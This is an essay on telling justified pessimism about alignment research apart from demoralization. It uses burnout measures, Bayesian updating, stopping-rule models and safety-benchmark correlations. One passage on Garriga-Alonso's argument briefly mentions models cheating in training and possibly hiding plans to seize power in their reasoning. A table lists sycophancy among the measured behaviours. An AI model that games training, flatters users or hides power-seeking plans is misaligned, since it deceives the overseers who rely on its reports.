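# Telling justified pessimism about alignment research from demoralization

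## What a judgment of futility claims, and why it is hard to check from the inside

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Many alignment researchers believe that a very capable system with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and they want reliable methods before anyone builds such a system. Some study the internals of neural networks to find out how a model arrives at its answers. Others look for ways to supervise a model whose work no person can check unaided, or try to state mathematically what it would take for an agent to accept correction. A research agenda is a line of such work with its own central idea, methods and expected route to a useful result. There are many agendas, and surveys can't examine each one closely. The *Shallow review of technical AI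 safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, sorts some 800 links and is based on only about two hours of work per entry.

The field is also preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to Thomas Kuhn, meaning that its members do not yet agree on its basic concepts, methods or standards of success. Alignment researchers do share a rough list of the phenomena and problems that worry them, as Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* points out, but they lack a common way of making progress on it. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* adds that there is no universally agreed description of the alignment problem itself, and that some people doubt the field will ever settle on one paradigm. As a result, researchers may not even agree on which agendas could work, according to *Disagreements about Alignment*.

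A complexity theorist who proves a new lower bound knows that colleagues will count it as a result, but an alignment researcher may work for two years and find that half the field thinks the work is irrelevant. Feedback is also slow, since many of the methods are meant for systems that do not exist yet. Some researchers working under these conditions come to judge their work futile, meaning they believe that continuing it will make no worthwhile difference. That judgment may rest on evidence, exhaustion, the mood of colleagues, or all of these together.

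### Five claims in one sentence

"My work is futile" can mean any of the following:

- The problem cannot be solved in time.
- This agenda will fail.
- The field is on the wrong track.
- My own contribution adds nothing.
- The work is no longer needed.

These claims need different evidence, and a person can hold one without holding the others. The last contradicts the first, though either can lead someone to resign.

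The best-known statement that time will run out comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent most of its two decades on alignment. Its leadership wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) had turned to informing policymakers and the public. Its claim compares the speed of alignment research with that of AI development, so evidence about the research alone cannot settle it. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments act together to suspend frontier AI research. A suspension would give alignment researchers more time, and the same research could then matter again. That may be part of why MIRI still does some alignment work, which its *Research* page describes as a fairly small part of its activities.

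A judgment about a single agenda is easier to test. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature will match a concept a person can understand. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had put a lot of work into them and wanted to know whether it was justified. They reasoned that a tool with great promise should already be able to do something new. So they tested the autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with tricks absent from the training data. They compared the results with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity directly. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector built on a single autoencoder feature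 could not fit the training data. One built on about twenty features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team found this disheartening, but it took an accumulation of similar results elsewhere to make them change course. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), for instance, matched several of the method's apparent successes with simpler baselines in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, though they allowed that it might still prove useful on other tasks. Smith and colleagues then gave fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority, kept them as one tool among several, and moved to other questions in interpretability. Later evidence has been mostly negative too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the known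 features in artificial data. Still, the DeepMind team would not call the agenda dead, and wrote that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that plausibly stand between humanity and survival. He attributes this to selection, which he illustrates with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check the answer. She correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides. He gets some toy results, feels that he is making progress, and stays. Funders can see his results and keep paying, although in Wentworth's account he has not advanced any problem that matters.

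If Wentworth is right, a sense of progress is poor evidence of progress, and a sense of futility may only mean that somebody has picked a hard problem. He is less convincing when he claims that most of the field is in Bob's position, which he takes as given and supports mainly by linking to earlier posts. One reviewer replied that much of what he condemns is sensible prioritization by tractability, and that in many fields most work is poor while a few people do good work anyway. Another liked the diagnosis but doubted that alignment research should aim to solve one given problem rather than build scientific understanding. The two sides partly disagree about what would count as success, and more results from Bob would not settle that. Wentworth does not conclude that nothing can be done, and he wants to recruit people with roughly the skill of a postdoctoral physicist.

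Evidence about the agenda has little bearing on the claim about one's own contribution. A researcher can add nothing to an agenda that succeeds, because a colleague would have had the same result a month later, while a mediocre researcher on a neglected question may add a good deal. People both underestimate and overestimate their own contribution. Self-doubt is common enough in the field to have its own advice literature. Torges (2026), in *You're not burning out because you're tired*, a first-person account of burnout in the effective altruism community, describes the opposite error, in which managers tell an employee that the mission depends on them and the employee takes this to mean that leaving would be a catastrophe.

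An optimist can also judge further alignment work futile. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso (2025) argues that models have become better at following their developers' intent as they have grown more capable, that they cheat less in training than the classic theory of misalignment would predict, and that existing tools "will probably suffice". On this view, much of the attention alignment now gets could go to animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds or the concentration of power. An obvious objection is that current models behave well because they could not yet seize power if they tried. Garriga-Alonso answers that they are also not capable enough to hide plans to do so in their written reasoning, and that nobody has observed them making any. This answer doesn't cover models that can hide their plans, which were always the worry. But the thesis is open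 to evidence, and Garriga-Alonso asks readers for some and still recommends doing "all the obvious things for alignment". Some researchers have left the field on similar grounds, and their cases come later.

### The difference the work makes

All five claims compare how things go with the work to how they go without it, so a low chance of overall success does not establish futility. If humanity has a 3% chance of coming through safely without a research programme and a 4% chance with it, failure is still by far the most likely outcome, but the programme has raised the odds by a percentage point, which matters a great deal when the stakes are this high. If the chance is 95% with or without the programme, the research is futile even though the outlook is excellent.

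*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects advice from several writers who have tried to live by this distinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the field's most prominent pessimist, told readers not to stake their emotions on survival and to act in ways that would at least earn some dignity. Jeffrey Ladish answered by comparing the situation to a card game in which a losing player works out which few draws could still win and plays towards those. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is more hopeful than either of them but gives similar advice. He recommends getting on with the work, since some of it will probably help. Their forecasts differ widely, but none of them concludes that effort is pointless.

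A gloomy forecast is still relevant, because if a problem is hard enough, one more paper may not detectably change the odds of solving it. The definition also refers to a *worthwhile* difference, which depends on what else the person could be doing. MIRI seems to have changed course after making this kind of comparison, judging that a little alignment research may still be worth doing but that policy work is worth more. A researcher who feels that everything is pointless usually hasn't made that comparison.

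Justified pessimism is a futility judgment, or a low estimate of success, that follows from the evidence and would change if the evidence did. Demoralization is a loss of hope and motivation that lowers a person's estimate of their work regardless of the evidence. Smith and colleagues are a fair example of justified pessimism because they said they would return to autoencoders if they saw an important and tractable new direction, or real progress on the method's core faults. A justified pessimist can still be wrong if the available evidence is misleading, and a demoralized person can be right without good reason. The same distinction applies to optimism, which may or may not change in response to bad news.

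### Burnout, and what its standard measure picks up

Burnout is related to demoralization in working people, and is more familiar. The World Health Organization included it in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) as an occupational phenomenon, and explicitly not as a medical condition. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines it as the result of chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, with three dimensions: exhaustion; mental distance from the job, or negativism or cynicism about it; and reduced professional efficacy. *Examining the evidence base for burnout* (Bianchi and Schonfeld, 2023) notes that this definition closely follows the Maslach Burnout Inventory, the most widely used measure of burnout.

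The general-occupations version of the Maslach Burnout Inventory has 16 items, with five on exhaustion, five on cynicism and six on efficacy. Respondents rate how often each one applies to them, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). The publisher's page, Mind Garden's *Maslach Burnout Inventory*, gives "I doubt the significance of my work" as a sample item from the cynicism scale. *Workaholism on Job Burnout*, which compares American and Chinese employees, uses another item from that scale, about having become more cynical over whether one's work contributes anything. The efficacy scale also has an item, which appears in *Secondary Traumatic Stress in Italian Police Officers*, about making "an effective contribution" to what the organization does. Mind Garden explains that this scale also covers whether people expect to go on being effective.

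A well-rested researcher who knows that her project is useless can score high on the inventory's cynicism items. She doubts the significance of her work every day, which scores 6, and doubts every day that it contributes anything, which scores another 6. A few times a week she notices that she has become less enthusiastic, which scores 5. Even with zeros on the two remaining cynicism items, her average is 3.4. The inventory's published profile boundaries put high cynicism above 2.86 on the general form. Because her exhaustion is low, she falls into the profile called Disengaged, although nothing is wrong with her and she has simply judged her project accurately.

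Mind Garden reports that the Disengaged profile lies closer to full burnout than the profile for exhaustion alone, and suggests that cynicism may be more central to burnout than exhaustion is. So an accurate belief can by itself produce what may be the core dimension of burnout. The inventory was built to study working populations, and the publisher warns that it is not a clinical diagnostic tool. Its authors withdrew the old cut-off scores in 2016 because they had no diagnostic validity; a "high" score had only meant one in the top third of the reference population.

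One could drop the troublesome scales. A 2021 consensus definition by a panel of 50 researchers and health professionals, quoted in *When work interferes with life*, does roughly that by reducing burnout to exhaustion from prolonged exposure to problems at work. This is better for judging whether a belief is sound, because it lets one record tiredness separately from the belief. *The Impact of Career Plateau on Job Burnout in the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives the example of an exhaustion item, "I feel used up at the end of a work day", which involves no opinion about whether the work is any good. Mind Garden objects that exhaustion alone misses the lost connection with one's work, which is a fair complaint if the aim is to treat burnout.

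Measuring burnout separately from pessimism does not make the two independent, because futile work can wear people out. In one version of Wentworth's story, Alice keeps working without making progress, instead of leaving, until she burns out. Her pessimism is still correct, and a friend who attributes it to burnout is mistaken.

Salamon (2024), in *Ayn Rand's model of "living money"; and an upside of burnout*, offers a toy model of how this could happen. The conscious, planning part of the mind has a limited stock of credit with the rest. It spends credit when it drags a person through disagreeable effort, and earns it back when the effort succeeds. Burnout happens when repeated failures use up the credit. If so, burnout carries some information about whether the work was well chosen. Salamon calls the model oversimplified and claims only anecdotal support for it. And in a field with slow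 feedback, well-chosen work may show no results for years and so drain credit as fast as badly chosen work. Torges's account further weakens the link between burnout and the value of the work. He thinks people burn out when they put more into work than they get back in meaning, autonomy, connection and recognition, so one person can thrive on 70 hours a week while another burns out on 35. Some of these returns depend on whether the work is worth doing, but a person can have autonomy and friendly colleagues either way.

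### How much the feeling is worth as evidence

How much a feeling of futility should change a researcher's estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the feeling if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In an invented example, a researcher thinks, before considering her feelings, that there is a 30% chance her agenda is dead, meaning that no further work on it would produce a useful result. Suppose that 70% of researchers with dead agendas feel futility, as do 50% of those with live ones, since live research also goes badly for long stretches. The likelihood ratio is 70/50, or 1.4. Of 1,000 researchers in her position, 300 have dead agendas and 210 of them feel futility, while 700 have live agendas and 350 of them feel it. So 210 of the 560 who feel futility have dead agendas, and her estimate should rise from 30% to 37.5%.

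Now suppose she is exhausted, and that exhausted people feel futility in 90% of dead agendas and 85% of live ones. The ratio falls to about 1.06, and the same count gives 270 out of 865, or about 31%. Her feeling is probably stronger than before, but it is almost no evidence that the agenda is dead. (A later section covers experiments on mood that bear on whether exhaustion works this way.) Not feeling futility would now be more informative, since an exhausted researcher who still felt hopeful could lower her estimate to 22%.

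The example assumes that exhaustion is equally common on dead and live agendas, but if Salamon is right, it is more common on dead ones. If it affects 60% of researchers on dead agendas and 40% of those on live ones, then 400 of the same 1,000 researchers are both exhausted and convinced of futility, and 162 of those 400, about 41%, have dead agendas. Nearly all of the rise from 30% comes from the exhaustion rather than the conviction. A tired pessimist could therefore have some reason for pessimism but be mistaken about what it is.

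A researcher can't see any of these rates from the inside. She works on a handful of agendas in her career and knows how each of them felt, but to estimate the ratio she would also need to know which were dead. In a preparadigmatic field, people still dispute that years later. She may also count the same evidence twice, by lowering her estimate of an agenda's chances after three failed experiments and then lowering it again because the failures left her feeling hopeless.

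A result such as the DeepMind team's comparison with a linear probe is better evidence, because the score does not depend on anyone's mood. Even so, Smith and colleagues did not consider any single negative result a strong reason to change their minds, since nobody yet knew which tasks suited the method. Several such results together are stronger evidence. Three independent tests, each with a modest likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiply to about 3.4 and would raise the researcher's probability from 30% to 59%.

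## What formal models say about persisting without results

Few agendas get three clean tests, so most researchers must decide how far to lower their confidence as time passes without a result, and when to leave. Economists and statisticians have studied general versions of this decision since the 1970s. Their models show which quantities the decision depends on and how fast confidence can reasonably fall when nothing happens, but not whether a particular agenda is viable.

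### Trying an option to find out what it is worth

The explore–exploit problem is the choice between trying uncertain options to learn about them and using the best option known so far. A researcher faces it when she decides whether to risk a year on a new agenda or stay with one that reliably yields modest papers. Simply picking the option with the highest expected value goes wrong because it ignores the freedom to drop an option that disappoints.

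*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) illustrates this with boxes. A person has an open box containing 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two closed ones, keeping only the best prize at the end. One closed box has an even chance of containing 14 and is otherwise empty. The other has a one-in-five chance of containing 18 and is otherwise empty. Taken alone, the closed boxes are worth 6 and 2.6 on average after the cost of opening them, both less than 10. Opening one is still worthwhile because the person can keep the 10 if it turns out to be empty. The best plan is to open the riskier box first, even though it is probably empty, and the safer one only if it is. This yields 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order.

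The Gittins index gives this order without comparing every plan. A closed box's index is the guaranteed prize at which opening the box stops being worthwhile. The safer box has an index of 12, because an even chance of gaining 2 more just covers the cost of 1. The riskier box has an index of 13, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 5 more also just covers that cost. The person opens the box with the highest index and stops once the prize in hand exceeds the index of every box still closed.

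By the same reasoning, an agenda that will probably fail can be the right one to try first if testing it takes little work and success would be valuable. But the proof requires that the options be independent and that each stay unchanged while the person works on another. Alignment agendas often share assumptions, so the failure of one can be evidence against related ones. Scully and Terenin describe the theorem as fragile, although the index often performs well in problems where it is no longer optimal.

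### A project that is either viable or dead

Research rarely reveals its value all at once, as opening a box does. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) offers a closer model. People divide their effort between a safe option with a known income and a risky option that is either good or bad. A good risky option pays out at random times, at a known average rate, and a bad one never pays. One payout therefore proves that the option is good, while a long wait without one only makes it look gradually worse. Keller and colleagues had in mind health authorities testing a new drug and oil companies exploring an unexplored site. The model also suits a research agenda whose first real breakthrough would show that the approach works.

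Let p₀ be the researcher's initial probability that her agenda is viable, meaning that it can produce breakthroughs at all. Let λ be its arrival rate, the average number of breakthroughs per year that it would produce if viable. A viable agenda stays silent for t years with probability e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718, and a dead one stays silent for certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agenda is viable after t years without a breakthrough is

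p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

Suppose half of 1,000 agendas are viable, and each viable one has λ = 0.2, or one breakthrough every five years on average. After two years, about 67% of the viable agendas, or 335, have had no breakthrough, and neither have the 500 that are not viable. The chance that an agenda without a breakthrough is viable is then 335 out of 835, or about 40%. If λ is 1, only 68 viable agendas have had no breakthrough after two years, and the chance is 68 out of 568, or about 12%.

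Two years without results are about 1.5 times as probable on a dead agenda as on a viable one when λ is 0.2, and 7.4 times as probable when λ is 1. The lower ratio is no stronger as evidence than one of the modest tests in the last section's example. Two colleagues who disagree about how quickly such work should produce results can therefore look at the same two years and reasonably put the probability that the agenda is viable at 40% and 12%.

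When feedback is slow, a lack of results is weak evidence and can justify pessimism only gradually. At λ = 0.2, a month without a breakthrough should lower a 50% estimate to 49.6%. A researcher whose estimate drops from 50% to 10% in one bad month can't attribute the drop to the lack of a breakthrough. She may have had other news, such as a failed experiment or a convincing critique. If not, exhaustion or her colleagues' mood becomes a likelier explanation.

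However, anyone who excuses a lack of results because the work is slow must also accept that success will be slow. After two years without results, the slow agenda has a 40% chance of being viable and the fast one has a 12% chance. Yet each has a 7% to 8% chance of a breakthrough in the following year, because a viable slow agenda is much less likely to produce anything soon.

### When to stop

Suppose a breakthrough brings a one-off prize V and the work costs c per year. During a short period dt, the researcher pays c·dt and has a chance pλ·dt of winning V, where p is her current belief that the agenda is viable. Working for that period is worthwhile if pλV is at least c, so she should stop when p falls below c/(λV). *Contests for Experimentation*, by Halac, Kartik and Liu, gives the same threshold. She only needs to look one short step ahead because p can only fall until a breakthrough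 comes, and there is no further prize after that.

The table shows what this implies if a breakthrough is worth 20 times the cost of a year's work and the researcher starts at 50%.

| Breakthroughs per year if viable (λ) | Belief after two silent years | Stop when belief falls below | Silent years until then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 45% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 25% | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 10% | 4.4 |
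| 1 | 12% | 5% | 2.9 |

The right amount of patience first rises with λ and then falls. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2013) attributes this to two opposing effects. At any given level of confidence in the project, a faster worker (higher λ) gains more from another period of effort, but she also loses confidence sooner if she gets no results. Slow progress can therefore justify either persisting for years or never starting.

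Someone who follows the rule perfectly will still abandon some viable agendas. In the second row, 333 of the 500 viable agendas produce a breakthrough within five and a half years, and the other 167 don't. Under the rule, everyone still waiting then quits, and a quarter of them are on viable agendas. Keller and colleagues point out that such mistakes are a normal part of the best strategy. A researcher can be right to leave an agenda that she thinks has a one-in-four chance of being viable, even if a colleague later makes it work. She doesn't need to believe that the agenda can't work, and telling herself so may make the decision easier but doesn't strengthen the case for leaving.

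A one-off prize also understates the value of some first results. In the original model by Keller and colleagues, a breakthrough shows that more will follow, and this justifies more patience. Write s for the yearly income from the safe option, g for the average yearly income from a good risky option, r for the rate at which the person discounts the future, and μ for r/λ. A person working alone should then switch to the safe option when belief falls to

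μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

With s = 1, g = 4, r = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, the threshold is about 6%. Someone who compared only the current incomes would switch at 25%. Starting from 50%, they would switch after five and a half years without a success, while someone using the 6% threshold would continue for thirteen and a half. An agenda whose first success would open up a whole line of work thus deserves much more patience than one that can at best solve a single problem.

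### What the simple model leaves out

A researcher does not know the value of λ. Suppose she gives her agenda a 50% chance of being viable and thinks that, if it is, λ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. After two years without a breakthrough, her belief in viability should be about 29%, between the two earlier figures. If the agenda is viable, the odds are now about five to one that λ is 0.2. Her estimate of pλ, the yearly rate of breakthroughs she can expect, has fallen by two thirds, from 0.30 to about 0.10, while her belief in viability has fallen by less than half. She can therefore lose most of her reason to continue even if she concludes that the agenda is slow rather than unviable.

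Results may also take time to appear after the work is done. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) adds a fixed delay of this kind to the breakthrough model. Belief then depends only on work old enough for its results to have appeared. With λ = 1 and a delay of 18 months, two years of silence reflect only the first six months of work, so belief falls from 50% to 38% instead of 12%. Silence during the first 18 months carries no information. The delay also makes the reward worth less, because it comes later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, this raises the belief that a lone investor needs by about 8%, so a threshold of 25% becomes 27%. In an extension, investors know only the probabilities of different delays, and they revise their estimates of both the delay and the technology as the silence continues.

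Klein and colleagues also find that when results arrive after a delay, a funding agency does better to alternate periods of falling and rising investment than to work at full speed and then quit. This is because new spending may duplicate earlier spending whose results haven't arrived yet. A lull in a research programme can therefore be part of a good plan and needn't mean that anyone has judged the work futile.

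Their real example is Didier Queloz, who began a doctorate on searching for exoplanets in 1992, when several teams had searched for years and found none. His supervisor, Michel Mayor, had started developing a new spectrograph two years earlier. In 1995 they used it to discover the first exoplanet, which later earned them a Nobel Prize. The older instruments' failure to find planets was a poor guide to what the new one would find. The case is encouraging, but people tell it because Queloz succeeded, and economics papers rarely mention students who made similar bets and found nothing.

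Most research also produces hints that fall short of a breakthrough. *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) works through a case with three possible outcomes per trial. A bad outcome lowers the log odds that the option is good by one fixed step, a good outcome raises them by one step, and a very good outcome raises them by two. The best policy is still to stop when belief first reaches a cut-off, but belief can now recover on the way there. If each step corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.5, three bad outcomes take a researcher from 50% to 23%, and one very good outcome brings her back to 40%. Hints justify such a recovery only if they are more common on viable agendas. In Wentworth's story, Bob would have got his toy results whether or not debate could ever work on the hard problem, so they should hardly have changed his estimate.

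The researcher must also count what she gives up by staying. If her best alternative would be worth b per year after its own costs, she should stay only while pλV is at least c + b. In the table's second row, an alternative worth as much per year as the work costs would double the threshold from 25% to 50%, and she should leave at once, even if nobody has any new doubts about the project.

Both sides of that comparison changed for MIRI. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Harlan (2024) adds in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that by the time MIRI moved to policy, it had also become, relatively speaking, more hopeful about policy. Pessimism about alignment would not have been enough for MIRI to decide what to do instead.

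The inequality leaves out money and years already spent, though a later section shows that people often count them. It includes the time and money needed to move to other work, because the researcher can still avoid spending them by staying. These matter more when she will have less time to use what she learns. Half a year of retraining takes up 5% of the remaining time if ten years remain, and 25% if two remain.

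### How a deadline changes the choice

Alignment researchers disagree about how long they have before someone builds a system that their methods would need to control. If T years remain, the chance of a breakthrough in time is p(1 − e^(−λT)). For the slow agenda after two empty years, with p = 0.40 and λ = 0.2, that chance is about 18% if three years remain and about 35% if ten remain.

Now suppose the researcher could move to another agenda, which she thinks has only a 25% chance of being viable but would produce a breakthrough a year if it were. She can move only once, because of the retraining involved. With ten years left, her present agenda has the better chance of a breakthrough, 35% against 25%. With three years left, the new one does, 24% against 18%, and it stays ahead at 23% if retraining takes the first six months. Short timelines can therefore justify leaving a slow agenda even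 though her beliefs about it haven't changed, and she may still think it more likely to be viable than the new one. Her pessimism is about the time left, so she should go back if she learns that AI development has slowed. If she could move freely, she would try the fast agenda first under either timeline and return to the slow one if nothing came of it.

A fixed deadline does not by itself change the threshold c/(λV), which compares the next month's cost with the next month's chance of success. It matters when a breakthrough needs further work before anyone can use it. If turning a result into a usable method takes a year, the breakthrough must come in the first two of the three remaining years, and the slow agenda's chance of success falls from 18% to 13%. An uncertain deadline acts like a high discount rate. If the chance to use any result will end at a random time, on average two years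 away, the discount rate r in Keller and colleagues' formula should be at least 0.5. With the other values unchanged, the threshold rises from 6% to 19%.

Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, study someone who must solve a problem by a fixed date. She can work on her first idea, which may be fundamentally flawed, or look for an alternative, which would then take time to develop into a solution. The theorem behind the Gittins index no longer applies, because the value of finding an alternative shrinks as the deadline approaches even if she does nothing. If she is optimistic about her first idea and has plenty of time, she should begin with it, switch to searching if it doesn't work, and switch back if the search also fails and little time is left. Switching back is the best use of her remaining time in the model, though colleagues might see it as desperation or a failure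 to learn.

Carnehl and Schneider, writing mainly about entrepreneurs, show that greater confidence in a first idea can reduce the overall chance of success, because it makes the person put off looking for alternatives until too little time is left to develop one. This should worry optimists in any field. A tighter deadline can increase that chance by making the person search earlier.

These calculations treat λ as constant, which may be wrong for alignment. If AI systems take over much of the research and raise the slow agenda's λ from 0.2 to 1, its chance of success within three years rises from 18% to 38%. A researcher who expects AI to advance very quickly but assumes her own work will continue at its old pace is too pessimistic. However, faster research is useful only if people can tell whether its results are right, and the same speed-up would also help rival agendas.

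### Working when the odds are low

Some researchers think that every option has poor odds. Yudkowsky addressed them in an April 2022 post, "Death with Dignity". According to *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short reconstruction of his argument, people who care deeply about a goal but see no decent chance of reaching it often do nothing instead of trying whatever has the best chance. Yudkowsky's remedy is to give them a goal they can reach, dignity, which he measures by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival.

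On a log-odds scale, every doubling of the odds counts the same, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. This keeps a small contribution from looking like nothing. The scale is a poor guide to whether to leave for another cause, because a gain of 17 percentage points is worth far more than a gain of one. If the effects of two ways of working on the same problem are known, log odds and ordinary probabilities rank them the same way.

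Ladish accepts the aim but finds the slogan depressing. In his reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he extends the card-game comparison to argue that people who see no way to win should look for one, perhaps by searching for new alignment strategies, recruiting exceptional researchers or finding policies that buy time. Rodriguez (2026) describes a similar attitude in a podcast conversation with Spencer Greenberg, the founder of ClearerThinking.org. She acts as if effort makes a difference, because she can't help if humanity is doomed from the start or if there was never a problem. Greenberg adds that it is overconfident to be certain of doom, and that any uncertainty leaves something to work for.

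A gloomier forecast is no reason to quit if it leaves the chance that the research matters unchanged. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is an 80% chance that humanity is lost whatever researchers do, a 10% chance that it is safe whatever they do, and a 10% chance that the outcome depends on their work. An optimist swaps the first two figures. If a research agenda would improve the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point in the worlds where the work matters, it adds a tenth of a percentage point overall by either estimate.

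Pessimism can become a reason to leave research once there is another use for the same effort. Suppose that, in a world that would otherwise be lost, policy work has a 1% chance of winning enough time for researchers to affect the outcome, and that half of the worlds given this time turn out well. The pessimist should expect policy work to add 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, four times as much as the agenda does. The optimist should expect it to add only 0.05 and should stay in research. MIRI's reasons for its change of course resemble the pessimist's. Neither Rodriguez's attitude nor Ladish's slogan conflicts with this, as long as people apply it to all their options, not just their current job.

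High stakes don't exempt an agenda from this comparison. If V is the survival of humanity, policy work and rival agendas aim at it too, so V cancels out, leaving a comparison of how much each option changes the odds. Without those alternatives, the stopping rule would seem to imply that everyone should continue forever, because c/(λV) is close to zero.

The argument also fails when people use it to excuse convenient assumptions. Yudkowsky warns against this, and Ladish agrees. A plan that needs three independent pieces of luck, each with a 20% chance, has less than a 1% chance of getting all three, and whoever follows it gives up what they could have done in all the other cases. Ladish still thinks it is legitimate to work on one necessary part of a solution while doubting that the other parts will arrive in time. Several readers replied that, unlike a card player, nobody in alignment knows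 all the ways to win. One unknown way may be that the danger is smaller than it looks, in which case a desperate plan could ruin a good outcome.

Rodriguez's habit of acting as if the problem is tractable does no harm if it only guides her choice of task. A researcher who also let it set her estimate of p would never lower that estimate, so she would never reach her stopping point, however many years passed without results.

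## What can be measured about progress in alignment research

The models in the last section use a count of breakthroughs, so somebody has to decide what qualifies as one. This was fairly easy for Queloz and Mayor's discovery because other astronomers could point their own instruments at the same star and check, but alignment researchers have no such check.

### Judging a field before it has standards

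Thomas Kuhn thought it normal for a young science to lack shared standards. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes how, before Newton, each writer on light felt forced to rebuild the subject from its foundations because the competing schools had no common assumptions. Kuhn writes that in such a period, evidence of progress is very hard to find except within schools. Members of a school can see that they are answering their own questions, but their rivals need not think those questions matter. Similarly, an interpretability researcher may have many results that impress only other interpretability researchers.

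A lack of agreed progress is weak evidence that alignment research will fail, since fields that later succeeded went through the same stage. But Kuhn wrote mostly about fields that got past that stage, and he left open how much of social science ever had.

Imre Lakatos proposed a test in 1970 that depends less on agreement. He thought scientists work in research programmes, whose members refuse to give up a few central assumptions but adjust auxiliary hypotheses when results go wrong. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, as when Halley's comet returned on schedule after Halley's death. It is degenerating if its members only explain failures after the event. By this standard, supporters of sparse autoencoders could answer the DeepMind team's negative results with a new design and a risky prediction about what it will do. If they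 answer every bad result by saying that the task was unsuitable, the agenda is degenerating.

Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test sets no time limit. Degenerating programmes sometimes recover. For example, William Prout suggested in 1815 that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight, about 35.5, seemed to refute him until chemists learned a century later that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes. If scientists may wait for a recovery, Feyerabend asked, why not wait a little longer? Lakatos conceded that people may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they admit its poor record. This helps a researcher describe her agenda honestly, but not decide whether to leave it. She can use an arrival rate to set a time limit, but she has to estimate the rate herself.

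Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) distinguishes accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means only working on it. A theory should have solved more problems than its rivals before we accept it. To justify pursuing it, it may be enough that it has lately been solving problems faster than they have, even if it is still far behind. An agenda can thus be worth trying even if it will probably fail, like the riskier box in the last section. Laudan's standard has a weakness here, though, because Bob, in Wentworth's story, solves problems quickly. Laudan would weigh the problems by importance, but alignment researchers disagree about which problems are important.

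### Safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and it is the closest thing AI research has to a shared measuring instrument. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models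 tend to score worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
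| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table are at least as closely tied to general ability as ordinary capability tests are to each other. Ren and colleagues warn that a company could train a larger model and advertise the resulting rise in these safety scores as safety research, which they call safetywashing. They also found that nobody can reliably predict by argument which benchmarks will have this problem.

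The finding is more useful for judging a researcher's contribution than for judging the safety of the models. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful about those questions, whatever the cause. But if bigger models would have improved anyway, people working on truthfulness can't treat the improvement as evidence that their work made a difference. An optimist who expects alignment to improve with capability may be happy with a correlation of 80%.

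A high correlation with capabilities across models does not show that a particular method is useless. The Brier score, one of the measures in *Safetywashing*, is a good example. It measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but it also rewards accuracy itself. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a purer measure of calibration error. The Brier score may still be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on one model. A researcher who wants credit for a safety method should therefore hold the model fixed and measure the difference the method makes. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing meaningful would also have one.

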